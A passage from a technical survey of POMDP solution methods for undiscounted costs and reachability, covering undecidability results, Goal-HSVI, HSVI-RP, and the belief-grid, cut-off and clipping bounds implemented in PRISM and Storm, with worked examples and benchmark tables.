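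From the third step on, the lower bounds satisfy $T_{k+2} = 2.6 + 0.15\,T_k$, so they approach the solution of $C = 2.6 + 0.15\,C$, which is 52/17. Looking once and then opening the door that the signal indicates also costs 52/17, so that policy is optimal.

### When the threshold equals the value

The lower bounds for the two doors approach 52/17 but never reach it, so an algorithm that only compared bounds with a threshold would run forever if asked whether some policy costs less than 52/17. Simple algebra answers this question for the two doors, but no algorithm can answer such threshold questions for every POMDP with positive costs.

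This follows from the earlier reduction for discounted rewards, rewritten with costs of 1, 2 and 3. Take any PFA and let the run end with probability ½ after every step. Every step costs 2, with one exception: the action "stop", which the agent can use once, costs 1 in an accepting state and 3 in any other state. Without the exception, the expected cost would be 2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 4. If the agent plays a word of length $n$ with acceptance probability $p$ and then stops, it expects to pay

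$$4 - \frac{2p-1}{2^n}.$$

Some policy costs less than 4 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above ½, which no algorithm can decide. As with discounted rewards, the construction does not settle whether an algorithm could decide if the value is *at most* a given threshold.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* extends the method for discounted objectives to models with uncertain probabilities. The method searches longer and longer horizons and halts if and only if the value is strictly above the threshold. The only obstacle is again a tie, where the value equals the threshold.

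### How large the least cost can be

The guarantee may take an impractically long time to obtain, because the least cost can be enormous. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent starts by entering one of several loops at random and cannot see which. The lengths of the loops are the first few prime numbers. At each step the agent can move on or try to leave. Moving on takes it to the next position with probability ½ and otherwise back to the start. Trying to leave from the last position of a loop succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise returns the agent to the start. Trying to leave from any other position leads to a trap.

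To be certain of avoiding the trap, the agent must wait until it would be in the last position of its loop, whichever loop it is in. With loops of lengths 2 and 3, this first happens at the sixth position it visits. Each attempt has probability 1/64 of getting there without being sent back and then leaving successfully. Most attempts end early and cost about three steps, so the least expected cost is 190 steps. Adding a loop of length 5 gives a model with 13 states, but raises the number of positions to 30 and the cost to about 3.2 billion steps. Adding another loop of length 7 gives a model with 20 states and a cost of about $5 \times 10^{63}$ steps.

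In their proof, Chatterjee and colleagues count every attempt at its full length, which gives 768 instead of 190 for the first two loops. This doesn't affect their conclusion that the least cost can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states. They also prove that the cost of the fallback policy is at most doubly exponential, which gives a matching upper limit.

The stopping rule works quickly on ordinary examples. Chatterjee and colleagues ran the exact algorithm on ten versions of small maze and robot problems, with 11 to 16 states and a relative tolerance of 10%. It stopped after 6 to 12 steps and took at most 17 seconds. In a maze with 12 states, it found a cost of 4.6 after seven steps.

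The exact algorithm did not finish within its 20-minute limit on the next larger problem, Hallway, an office corridor with 61 states. For models with up to 12,545 states, the researchers replaced the exact algorithm with a variant of RTDP-Bel, an older method that runs simulations, rounds beliefs to a grid and stores a cost estimate for each grid point. The rounding removes the guarantee, since the estimates may oscillate and are not necessarily upper or lower bounds on the true cost.

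### Goal-HSVI

*Goal-HSVI* (Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, 2018) presented the first practical algorithm with provably converging bounds for problems with positive costs. It adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced in 2004 for discounted problems. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2004, online version 2012) reports that HSVI was more than 100 times faster than other value-iteration methods on some benchmarks.

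HSVI saves work by keeping bounds for all beliefs at once. A fixed policy's expected cost at a belief is the average of its expected costs from each state, weighted by the belief. The upper bound at a belief is the smallest such average among the policies found so far. The minimum cost over all policies is a concave function of the belief, so HSVI can compute lower bounds at selected beliefs and interpolate linearly to get valid lower bounds at the beliefs in between.

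The search consists of trials that begin at the initial belief. At each belief, the algorithm chooses the action with the smallest lower bound on its cost. It then follows the observation that contributes most to the uncertainty. To calculate each observation's contribution, it subtracts a small allowance from the gap between the bounds at the resulting belief and multiplies the result by the observation's probability. It updates both bounds at every belief on the way down and again on the way back.

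For the two doors, suppose the algorithm starts with a lower bound of 1, from an agent that sees the goal, and an upper bound of 7, from random choices. It treats the two sides alike. In a trial of two steps, it looks first, because looking has a lower bound of 2, less than the 3.5 for opening a door. It then opens the door that the signal indicates. After the updates, the bounds on the cost from the start are 2.9 and 3.575.

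Without discounting, the original HSVI can fail in three ways, and Goal-HSVI has a remedy for each:

- HSVI takes its first upper bounds from policies that repeat one action forever. Such a policy may never reach the goal, which makes its cost infinite. Goal-HSVI starts from a policy that chooses actions at random.
- A trial may never end. With discounting, the gap that HSVI tolerates grows with depth, but without discounting it stays the same. In one example by Horák and colleagues, waiting costs 1, while any action that could end the run costs about 50 at every belief the agent can reach. During the trial, the lower bound on the cost of waiting never exceeds 6, so the search chooses to wait forever. Goal-HSVI limits the depth of each trial.
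- A new trial may repeat the previous one exactly. Goal-HSVI keeps a list of fully explored histories and avoids them.

The depth limit rests on the same argument as the horizon of 2014. Let $C$ be the largest cost of the random policy from any state, $c_{\min}$ the smallest cost of a step, and $\eta$ a setting between 0 and 1. A trial ends when the gap is at most $\eta\varepsilon$ or when its depth reaches

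$$T = \frac{C}{c_{\min}}\cdot\frac{C-\eta\varepsilon}{(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon}.$$

Runs reach this depth with probability at most $(1-\eta)\varepsilon/(C-\eta\varepsilon)$, because otherwise their steps alone would push the expected cost above $C$. The runs cut off at the limit are therefore too rare to widen the final gap beyond $\varepsilon$. With $\eta = 0$ and a smallest cost of 1, the limit is $C^2/\varepsilon$, which is again 490 steps for the two doors. In practice, the algorithm starts with a limit of one step and raises it when it has explored everything within the limit or when progress becomes too slow.

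The convergence proof assumes that the agent can reach the goal from every state. If a model has traps, the algorithm can first restrict the agent to allowed actions.

Horák and colleagues compared Goal-HSVI with RTDP-Bel on eight problems. They allowed Goal-HSVI 15 minutes and a tolerance of 2, and gave RTDP-Bel 150,000 trials. They then simulated each policy 250,000 times, ending every run after 2,000 steps. RockSample is about a rover that collects valuable rocks, and in Sequencing a robot must inspect targets in a given order. These are six of the results:

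| Problem | States | Bounds from Goal-HSVI | Simulated cost, Goal-HSVI | Simulated cost, RTDP-Bel | RTDP-Bel runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 60 | 12.8 to 15.0 | 14.4 | 64.7 | 97.5% |
| Hallway 2 | 92 | 13.4 to 66.4 | 29.2 | 356.1 | 83.5% |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 257 | 229.0 to 231.0 | 231.0 | 230.9 | 100% |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 3,201 | 310.8 to 336.5 | 336.5 | 336.3 | 100% |
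| Sequencing, 2 targets | 121 | 14.0 to 16.0 | 15.5 | 138.9 | 93.8% |
| Sequencing, 4 targets | 601 | 32.5 to 51.0 | 43.4 | 1,426.5 | 29.6% |

Goal-HSVI's policies always reached the goal, but its bounds came within the tolerance of each other on only two of the eight problems, the smallest RockSample and the smallest Sequencing. For Hallway, the bounds prove that no policy costs 12 or less and that some policy costs at most 15, but a threshold of 14 remains undecided.

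The lower bound for Hallway also casts doubt on the cost of about 6 reported in 2014 for both approximate methods. Those results were for a version with 61 states, in which each step also costs 1. If the two versions are equivalent, no policy could have achieved that cost, but they may differ in some detail.

Tomasek, Horak and colleagues (2021) extended this approach in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* by adding an opponent who sees the full state and tries to maximize the agent's cost of reaching the goal. Their algorithm solves a series of depth-limited versions of the game. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) extends the approach to problems in which updating the belief takes a lot of computing time.

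### When steps cost nothing

Allowing free steps makes approximation impossible again, even if no cost is negative. A Condon–Lipton automaton gives an example when permanent acceptance is the goal, an added action, "give up", also leads to the goal but costs 1, and all other steps are free. An agent that must reach the goal with probability 1 can play any word and give up if the automaton has not accepted it. Its least expected cost is 1 minus the best acceptance probability, so it is either below 0.01 or at least 0.99, and no algorithm can decide which.

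The proof for positive costs fails when costs can be zero, because a run may continue past $k$ steps without accumulating any cost, so $\alpha_k$ need not shrink as $k$ grows. Goal-HSVI's depth limit has $c_{\min}$ in the denominator, so it grows to infinity as $c_{\min}$ approaches 0. Goal-HSVI therefore gives no guarantee for the probability of reaching a goal, since waiting has zero cost in that problem.

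Ho and colleagues adapted the search to this problem in 2024. The agent now maximizes a probability, so the upper bound is the optimistic one, and free loops can keep it too high. For the agent that could wait or make a single attempt with an even chance of success, the upper bound $x$ must satisfy $x = \max(x, ½)$. Every number from ½ to 1 satisfies this equation, so the bound can stay above the true value, which is the smallest solution, ½.

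Their algorithm, HSVI-RP, avoids this by periodically recalculating the upper bounds from below. It keeps the current upper bounds at beliefs on the edge of the explored region and resets those inside to their lower bounds. Value iteration then raises the inner values until they stop changing, which gives the smallest solution for that region. The algorithm also merges identical beliefs to detect loops, and favours actions and observations it has rarely explored.

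HSVI-RP's bounds are correct whenever it stops. Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound converges if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. This condition fails, for instance, in the two-door problem with a trap, which has no optimal policy. They give no general guarantee for the upper bound and note that on some problems it does not converge.

On eight of eleven benchmark models, the two bounds came within about 0.001 of each other. In one of these models, a robot must cross a grid of 20 by 20 cells while avoiding obstacles. In 33 seconds, HSVI-RP computed bounds of 0.782 and 0.783 on the robot's highest possible probability of success. The other tools' best lower bound was 0.667, and their only upper bound was 1.

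Ho and colleagues also tested whether a discounted solver could do the same job on this grid, where the true probability is about 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.95, the solver gave bounds of 0.028 and 0.049. With a factor of 0.99999, it came close, with bounds of 0.781 and 0.782. With a factor even closer to 1, it gave only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. The factor of 0.99999 failed on a model of a robot that must refuel on its way, giving bounds of 0.218 and 0.987 for a true value of about 0.445, so a user would not know in advance which factor to choose.

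Longer journeys remain difficult for HSVI-RP as well. On the largest refuelling model, with 6,834 states, it found a policy with a success probability of at least 0.328, better than any from the other tools, but its upper bound was still 0.999.

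## Proving that no policy does better: belief grids, 1991 to 2020

Goal-HSVI and HSVI-RP choose the beliefs at which they compute bounds during the search. An older method starts from a finite grid of beliefs and treats every other belief as a mixture of grid beliefs. This turns the POMDP into a finite MDP that standard solvers can handle. The value of that MDP is an over-approximation, so no policy for the POMDP can do better.

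### Why a mixture overstates the value

Suppose the agent maximises the probability of reaching a goal, and let $v_\sigma(s)$ be the probability that policy $\sigma$ succeeds from state $s$. From a belief $b$, the policy succeeds with probability $\sum_s b(s)\,v_\sigma(s)$. If $b$ is a mixture of two other beliefs, $b = w\,b_1 + (1-w)\,b_2$, then

$$\sum_s b(s)\,v_\sigma(s) = w\sum_s b_1(s)\,v_\sigma(s) + (1-w)\sum_s b_2(s)\,v_\sigma(s) \;\le\; w\,V(b_1) + (1-w)\,V(b_2).$$

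This holds for every policy, so the value $V(b)$ is also at most $w\,V(b_1) + (1-w)\,V(b_2)$. A function with this property is convex.

The right-hand side is what an agent could achieve if a helper picked $b_1$ with probability $w$ and $b_2$ otherwise, drew the state from the chosen belief, and told the agent at no cost which belief it was. The agent could then use the best policy for that belief. Without the hint, it must use the same policy for both.

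Take the two-door problem with a trap behind the wrong door, and suppose the agent must open a door at once. If it believes that the goal is on the left with probability $p$, its best chance of success is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Now use a grid of thirds, with the beliefs 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1:

- The belief 0.85 is a mixture of 2/3 (weight 0.45) and 1 (weight 0.55). Interpolation gives 0.45 × 2/3 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.85, which is exact, because the agent would open the left door at both grid beliefs.
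- The belief ½ is an equal mixture of 1/3 and 2/3. The value at each is 2/3, so interpolation gives 2/3, although the true value is ½. The hint here tells the agent which door is the better bet.

In this example, a coarser grid with spacing ½ would give the exact value at every belief, because it contains ½, the belief at which the best action changes. A finer grid can therefore give a worse bound.

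For minimum costs, the inequality is reversed, so a mixture gives a lower bound, as in Goal-HSVI.

### From a grid to a finite process

Lovejoy (1991), in *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, used a finite grid of beliefs to construct upper and lower bounds on the value. The uniform grid of resolution $M$ contains every belief whose probabilities are multiples of $1/M$. For $n$ states that share an observation, it has

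$$\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}$$

points. Nine such states need 12,870 points at resolution 8 and about 10.5 million at resolution 24.

The grid process moves in two stages. From a grid belief $g$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$, and Bayes' rule gives the exact new belief $g_{a,o}$. If this belief is not on the grid, the process jumps to one of the surrounding grid beliefs at random. With $\delta_b(g')$ for the weight of grid belief $g'$ in the mixture that makes up $b$, the transition probability is

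$$P(g' \mid g,a) = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid g,a)\;\delta_{g_{a,o}}(g').$$

The agent sees which grid belief the process jumps to, so it may receive extra information about the state at every step. At resolution 1, every grid belief assigns probability 1 to a single state, so the agent always learns the state and the result is the value of the fully observable MDP.

Most early grid methods assumed discounting or a deadline. Yu and Bertsekas extended the approach to long-run average cost in *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost* (2004, online version 2012). Yu's *Approximate solution methods for partially observable Markov and semi-Markov decision processes* (2006) showed that the approach also gives lower bounds on undiscounted total cost, which made it usable for verification.

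### The PRISM implementation, 2015 and 2017

Norman, Parker and Zou built the grid method into PRISM in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) and published a longer account in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems* (2017). Their tool also accepts models with clocks, which it converts into finite POMDPs by restricting the clocks to whole-number values.

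The conversion preserves the best probabilities and expected rewards under a few conditions, one of which is that the system resets only clocks that are not already at zero. In one example, an agent with real-valued clocks can wait for a tiny time $\varepsilon$, see whether the next transition resets the clock, and so learn the hidden location at almost no cost. The least expected cost is 0, but it rises to 0.5 with whole-number clocks because the agent must wait for either 0 or 1 time units.

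PRISM computes both bounds from the same grid. Value iteration on the grid process gives the over-approximation. The tool then follows the exact beliefs of the POMDP, choosing the best action at each one according to the grid values. This produces a finite-state controller, and the induced Markov chain gives the under-approximation. If the bounds are too far apart, the tool can repeat the calculation with a higher grid resolution.

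The 2017 paper illustrates this with a robot in a maze that sees only the walls around it and wants to reach a target in as few moves as possible. In a maze with 11 locations, a grid of 19 beliefs gives the exact answer of 4.3 moves, against 3.9 for a robot that sees where it is. With three more locations, the results are:

| Resolution | Grid beliefs | Lower bound on moves | Moves under the policy found |
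|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.38 | infinite |
| 3 | 74 | 4.87 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.88 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.07 | 5.31 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

The policy found at resolution 2 does not reach the target with probability 1, so its expected number of moves is infinite. The tool finds an optimal policy from resolution 3 onward, but it needs resolution 6 to prove that no policy is better.

The 2015 paper applied the method to three practical systems. In the NRL pump, a device that passes messages between a low-security and a high-security network, the high side tries to leak a secret bit through the timing of its acknowledgements. In a scheduling problem, the scheduler cannot see whether a processor has gone to sleep. In a non-repudiation protocol, the sender secretly picks a number from 1 to $K$, and a dishonest recipient tries to get the message while still being able to deny receiving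 it. These are some of the results:

| System | States | Most states with one observation | Resolution | Grid beliefs | Time | Bounds | Value if the state is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, chance of guessing the bit | 243 | 3 | 2 | 342 | 0.7 s | 0.940 to 0.992 | 1 |
| Pump, same model | 243 | 3 | 40 | 4,845 | 4.0 s | 0.940 to 0.941 | 1 |
| Scheduler, least running time | 5,002 | 2 | 2 | 6,447 | 3.2 s | 14.69 | 14.44 |
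| Protocol, K = 4, chance of cheating | 365 | 5 | 24 | 79,278 | 5.9 s | 0.25 | 1 |
| Protocol, K = 8, chance of cheating | 1,273 | 9 | 8 | 318,312 | 305 s | 0.125 to 0.237 | 1 |

For the protocol, a fully observable analysis gives a chance of 1, because the recipient could read the secret number. The grid method proves that the chance is exactly ¼ for $K = 4$. For $K = 8$, the tool's policy achieves the true chance of 1/8, but the tool could not prove that this is the true chance because higher grid resolutions exceeded its 8 GB of memory. The scheduler has four times as many states but is far easier to analyse, since each observation leaves at most two possible states.

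### The Storm method of 2020

Bork and colleagues rebuilt the approach in Storm in 2020. They call the grid a foundation, and it can be any finite set of beliefs that can be mixed to produce every reachable belief. Storm uses a separate resolution for each observation, so it can concentrate grid points where they matter.

The choice of neighbours determines how much the hints reveal. In their nine-state example, three states share an observation, and one reachable belief gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If the neighbours are the three certainties, the weights are also 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and the agent learns the exact state. Suppose instead that a belief divided ¼ to ¾ between the second and third states replaces certainty about the third. The weight $w$ of this mixed belief must supply all of the third state's probability:

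$$\tfrac34\,w = \tfrac13, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \tfrac49.$$

It also contributes ¼ × 4/9 = 1/9 to the second state's probability of 1/6, leaving a weight of 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18 on the belief that is certain of that state. The agent now learns the exact state with probability 5/9 instead of 1.

For uniform grids, Storm finds a belief's neighbours with Freudenthal triangulation, a standard scheme that divides the belief space into small triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The neighbours are the corners of the triangle that contains the belief.

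Storm builds the grid on the fly, which leaves out the many grid beliefs that never arise. It starts from the initial belief, computes the successors of each belief it reaches and adds only the grid beliefs that appear as neighbours. For a maze with 15 states and a grid resolution of 12, PRISM used 6,218 grid beliefs and took 4.9 seconds, while Storm used 733 and took less than a second. Both gave a bound of 6.32 moves.

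**Cut-offs.** Storm may also stop exploring at a belief $b$ and assign it an upper bound instead. Convexity supplies one, because every belief is a mixture of certainties:

$$V(b) \;\le\; \sum_s b(s)\,V_{\text{MDP}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{MDP}}(s)$ is the best probability of reaching the bad states from $s$ when the state is visible. If $b$ gives probability ¼ to a state with a visible value of 0.2 and ¾ to one with a visible value of 1, the bound is 0.8. Storm then adds a transition that leads to a bad state with probability 0.8 and to a harmless final state with probability 0.2. The total stays an over-approximation, since the cut-off can only help the attacker.

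**Refinement.** A model checker solves the resulting finite MDP and returns an upper bound for the initial belief. If this bound is at or below the limit, Storm has verified the system. Otherwise Storm refines the MDP by exploring beliefs it had cut off, adding grid beliefs, reconnecting old transitions to new and closer neighbours, or combining these methods.

To keep this manageable, Storm explores a belief further only if a nearly optimal policy of the previous MDP could reach it and the relative gap between the bounds there exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 10% and falls by a factor of four in each round. Storm uses guessed simple policies for the POMDP to compute the lower bounds for this test. It also limits how many beliefs it explores in a round.

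To decide where the grid needs more points, Storm scores each approximated belief by the largest weight $\delta$ among its neighbours:

$$\text{score} = \frac{n\,\delta - 1}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of states in the belief's support. A belief over two states that lies halfway between its neighbours scores 0, and one with a neighbour of weight 0.9 scores 0.8. Storm first refines observations whose worst belief scores low. It starts with resolution 3 and doubles it each time, so every new grid contains the old one and avoids the jump from halves to thirds that spoiled the bound for the two doors.

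For the nine-state example, making the state visible gives an upper bound of 1. A foundation of the nine certainties and two mixed beliefs lowers it to ¾. This is enough to prove that a system meets a limit of 0.8, but not a limit of 0.7, even though no policy achieves 0.7. Proving that the system meets the 0.7 limit requires a finer foundation. No refinement can prove that it meets a limit of 0.65, because some policy achieves 0.65.

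### Benchmarks

Bork and colleagues compared Storm with PRISM on robot and protocol models, with limits of one hour and 32 GB of memory. The models in the table have infinitely many reachable beliefs. "Grid" here means a robot's floor plan. In Refuel, a robot must recharge on its way. In Drone, the task is to avoid a moving obstacle that is visible only from nearby, and in Rocks it is to collect samples. The last column shows the best bound Storm found in up to 30 minutes of refinement.

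| Model | States | Value if the state is visible | Policy found without a belief grid | PRISM, resolution 4 | Storm, resolution 4 | Storm, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles, highest probability | 17 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.21 to 1 (2 s) | at most 1 (under 1 s) | at most 0.94 |
| Grid, least cost | 17 | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.4 to 6.31 (3 s) | at least 5.4 (under 1 s) | at least 5.92 |
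| Refuel, highest probability | 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 | out of time | at most 0.71 (under 1 s) | 0.67, exact |
| Refuel, larger | 470 | 0.99 | 0.45 | out of memory | at most 0.76 (7 s) | at most 0.58 |
| Drone, highest probability | 1,226 | 0.98 | 0.84 | out of time | at most 0.96 (7 s) | at most 0.97 |
| Rocks, least cost | 6,553 | 16.5 | 35.4 | out of time | at least 19.9 (1 s) | 20, exact |

Storm was several orders of magnitude faster on some models. Bork and colleagues attribute this mainly to on-the-fly construction and better engineering, since cut-offs made no noticeable difference when the grid was fixed. But cut-offs were essential for Rocks, where the refinement loop found a small MDP that gives the exact answer.

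The refinement loop does not always beat a resolution chosen by hand. For the grid with costs, a fixed resolution of 12 proved a lower bound of 6.18 in under four minutes, whereas refinement had reached only 5.92 when memory ran out. For the drone, refinement never matched the bound that a fixed resolution of 4 gave in seven seconds.

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. Storm solved Rocks, which has 6,553 states, exactly, but left a gap between its bounds on a floor plan with 17 states. Most of the computing time went into storing beliefs and finding their neighbours rather than solving the finite MDP.

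Some models, including all those from the PRISM papers, have only finitely many reachable beliefs, and a grid may then give worse results than expanding the beliefs exactly. For the protocol with $K = 8$, exact expansion in Storm took less than a second and gave the true value of 1/8, while PRISM's upper bound at resolution 12 was 0.22. In a cryptographic model with about 70,000 states, exact expansion gave a probability of 0.2 in eight seconds. The grid of resolution 12 took 155 seconds to prove an upper bound of 0.84, because its hints revealed most of the information that the protocol hides.

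### Where refinement stalls

Exploration with cut-offs makes slow progress when a sequence of beliefs converges to a limit without reaching it. This happens in the nine-state example, where each step changes the belief a little less than the one before. Every new belief is another state to explore, and a cut-off there gives a poor bound because some states in the belief have a visible value of 1. A grid avoids the endless sequence by mapping its later beliefs to the same few neighbours, but has the drawback of introducing hints.

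When waiting has no cost, the hints can add up until the bound is useless. One example is the automaton behind the value-one problem with its parameter set to ½, which makes its true value ½. Its action *check* accepts from L and rejects from R, while *sim* leads from either state back to the start, C, with probability ½. In this example, the agent observes only acceptance and rejection.

After one *check* and one *sim*, the belief is ½ for C and ¼ each for L and R. On a grid of halves, this is an equal mixture of a belief split evenly between C and L and a belief split evenly between C and R. In the grid process, the agent learns which of the two holds.

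If R is ruled out, the agent plays *check*, which accepts with probability ½ and otherwise starts a new round, so it never rejects. If L is ruled out, the agent plays *sim* until the grid belief is certainty about C, and then starts again. It can repeat this as often as needed, so the grid process reaches acceptance with probability 1.

A finer grid makes the hints weaker and rarer but does not remove them. At resolution $M$, the process reaches beliefs that rule out R and give L a probability of at least $1/M$, and the agent can wait for as many of these beliefs as it needs. The upper bound is therefore 1 at every resolution, twice the true value. Cut-offs do not lower this bound either. An agent that sees the state would play *check* in L but never in R, so it would also succeed with probability 1.

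This example contradicts a claim in the 2017 paper by Norman and colleagues. Citing Yu's thesis, they state that the grid bounds converge as the resolution grows when all rewards are non-negative and every total is finite, and they extend this to the probability of reaching a target. The guarantee cannot hold in general for the highest probability. It also conflicts with the earlier result that no computable upper bounds converge for every POMDP. The abstract of Yu's thesis mentions convergence only under certain assumptions.

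### What the tools support

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes the software as it stood at a 2023 tool comparison. PRISM still uses the uniform grid and returns both bounds together, for ordinary POMDPs and for models with clocks. Users can inspect or simulate the policy it finds. Storm computes the two bounds independently, using a grid for the over-approximation and exact beliefs for the under-approximation, and also handles almost-sure reachability. PAYNT searches for finite-state controllers, so it gives only under-approximations.

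Memory and time still limit both grid methods. On the 17-state floor plan with costs, PRISM failed at resolutions above 11. Its bound at resolution 3 was unusually good for such a coarse grid. On a Refuel model larger than the two in the table, Storm ran out of its 32 GB of memory at resolutions above 5.

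## Guaranteed values from partial exploration of beliefs, 2022

A belief grid gives an upper bound on the value any policy can achieve. Showing that some policy achieves at least a given value requires an under-approximation. In their 2022 paper, Bork, Katoen and Quatmann ask whether the best expected total reward for reaching a goal is below a given threshold, and they compute lower bounds on that reward by exploring a finite part of the belief MDP. If such a bound reaches the threshold, the best reward is not below it.

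### Why interpolation fails in this direction

Interpolation overstates what an agent can achieve because it gives the agent extra information about the state. A lower bound therefore has to be computed from exact beliefs, using a value known not to exceed the true one at each belief where exploration stops.

If rewards are never negative, 0 is always safe. The three-state example from the 2022 paper shows how far this gets. The two non-goal states look alike. Waiting moves the agent from the first to the second with probability ½, and the final action ends the run, earning 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. After $n$ waiting steps, the belief is

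$$\Big(\frac{1}{2^n},\; 1-\frac{1}{2^n}\Big),$$

so waiting $n$ times and then taking the final action earns $1-(1/2)^n$ on average. Seven waiting steps give 0.992, which proves that the value exceeds 0.99, and ten give 0.999.

The first state remains possible after any number of waiting steps, so no policy attains the value of 1. In this example, for any threshold below 1, a lower bound obtained from some policy can therefore show that the value exceeds it, but no such bound can show that the value is at least 1.

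### Cut-offs

A better number than 0 is the value of a policy that the tool already knows. Let $\sigma$ be such a policy and $v_\sigma(s)$ its expected reward from state $s$. If exploration stops at belief $b$, the tool credits $b$ with

$$\sum_s b(s)\,v_\sigma(s).$$

In the finite MDP, this becomes a single transition that grants the credit and ends the run. The credit takes little computation. If $\sigma$ is a small finite-state controller, solving one set of linear equations gives $v_\sigma$ for every state and memory state, and each new belief then needs only a weighted average of these values.

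The bound is sound because some policy for the POMDP achieves it. In the POMDP, the agent can follow any policy for the finite MDP until it reaches an unexplored belief, then switch to $\sigma$. This gives the same expected reward as the original policy has in the finite MDP. The best value in the finite MDP therefore cannot exceed the value of the POMDP. The argument still holds if the tool keeps several policies and uses the best one at each unexplored belief.

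In the three-state example, let $\sigma$ choose between waiting and the final action with equal probability at each step. It earns 1 from the second state and $v = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12\big)$ from the first, so $v = 1/3$. After two waiting steps, the belief is (1/4, 3/4) and the credit is 1/12 + 3/4, about 0.83, whereas taking the final action there would earn only 0.75.

Cut-offs also work for costs, where the credit is an upper bound on the least cost. The random policy for the original two doors costs 7 wherever the goal is. Using it at every belief where exploration stops gives these bounds:

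| Steps explored | Upper bound on the least cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.65 |
| 3 | 3.575 |
| 4 | 3.148 |
| 5 | 3.136 |
| 6 | 3.072 |

Six steps are enough to prove that some policy costs at most 3.1, but four are not. The 2014 method for positive costs also switched to the random policy, and after five steps its policy cost 3.17, slightly more than the 3.136 in the table. It planned the first five steps without considering what came next, so it used the fifth for a low-cost look whose result the random policy did not use. An agent that takes the cut-off value into account opens a door instead.

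The bound depends heavily on the choice of $\sigma$. If the tool had started with the policy that looks once and then opens the signalled door, the bound would have been the optimal 52/17 before any exploration. The cut-off cost would have been infinite with a policy that only ever looks.

When rewards are non-negative, the lower bounds are at least the best reward obtainable within the explored number of steps, so they converge to the value as exploration deepens, even with a poor $\sigma$.

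### Clipping a belief

The other technique in the 2022 paper, belief clipping, replaces an unexplored belief with a nearby one that the finite MDP already contains. It removes a little probability from the belief, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and assigns the worst possible value to the removed part.

Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability removed from state $s$, let $\Delta$ be the total removed, and let $\tilde b$ be the belief that remains after rescaling. Then

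$$b = (1-\Delta)\,\tilde b + \mu.$$

Any policy $\sigma$ earns the corresponding average from $b$. Let $w(s)$ be the lowest expected reward that any policy could earn from $s$, even one that sees the state and tries to do badly. Replacing $v_\sigma(s)$ with $w(s)$ on the removed part gives

$$V_\sigma(b) = (1-\Delta)\,V_\sigma(\tilde b) + \sum_s \mu(s)\,v_\sigma(s) \;\ge\; (1-\Delta)\,V_\sigma(\tilde b) + \sum_s \mu(s)\,w(s).$$

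This holds for every policy, including those that come arbitrarily close to the best result from $\tilde b$. Hence

$$V(b) \;\ge\; (1-\Delta)\,V(\tilde b) + \sum_s \mu(s)\,w(s).$$

Interpolation also splits a belief into parts, but it lets the agent use the best policy for each part. Clipping uses a single policy, chosen for $\tilde b$, and assumes the worst case for the rest of the belief.

For the three-state example, clip (1/4, 3/4) to (0, 1). This removes the first state's probability of 1/4, and dividing the remaining 3/4 by 3/4 gives certainty about the second state. The value there is 1, and the worst outcome from the first state is 0, since the agent might take the final action too early. The bound is

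$$\tfrac34\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 0 = \tfrac34.$$

That is worse than the 0.83 from the coin-tossing cut-off. Clipping helps when the known policy is poor but exploration has found a good one for a nearby belief. Suppose a robot is in state A with probability 0.99 and in B with probability 0.01, and the known policy succeeds from A with probability 0.2 and never from B. A cut-off gives 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.198. If the tool has already found a policy that succeeds from A with probability 0.9, clipping B gives 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891.

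Clipping also helps when beliefs converge to a limit they never reach. Bork and colleagues warned in 2020 that exploration with cut-offs can get stuck in this situation. If the finite MDP contains the limit, the tool can clip a late belief in the sequence to it with little loss. But the losses compound when a run passes through many clips. A loss of 1% at each of 50 clips reduces the probability of success from 1 to about 0.61, and a policy that has to pass through such a clip forever has value 0 in the finite MDP.

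Clipping is harder with costs because the worst case is the highest cost any policy could run up, which is infinite if the agent can put off the goal forever. In the two-door example, the agent can do this by looking repeatedly, so clipping even a millionth of the probability gives an infinite upper bound. Cut-offs avoid this problem because they use the cost of a particular policy instead of the worst one.

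### Finding the smallest clip

Clipping $b$ to a candidate $c$ is possible only if no state has to gain probability. In other words, $(1-\Delta)\,c(s)$ must be at most $b(s)$ for every state. The smallest possible clip is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \min_{s:\,c(s)>0}\frac{b(s)}{c(s)}.$$

From (1/4, 3/4), this gives 3/4 for the candidate (1, 0), 1/2 for (1/2, 1/2), and 1/4 for (0, 1), which is the clip computed above.

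Bork, Katoen and Quatmann find the smallest clip with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One way to write such a program gives each candidate $c$ a variable $x_c$ that is 1 if the program selects it and 0 otherwise. The program minimises $\Delta$, a number between 0 and 1, subject to

$$\sum_c x_c = 1, \qquad (1-\Delta)\,c(s) \le b(s) + 1 - x_c \quad\text{for every candidate } c \text{ and state } s.$$

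For the selected candidate, the second constraint is the condition for a valid clip. For all other candidates, the constraint's right-hand side is at least 1, so the constraint has no effect.

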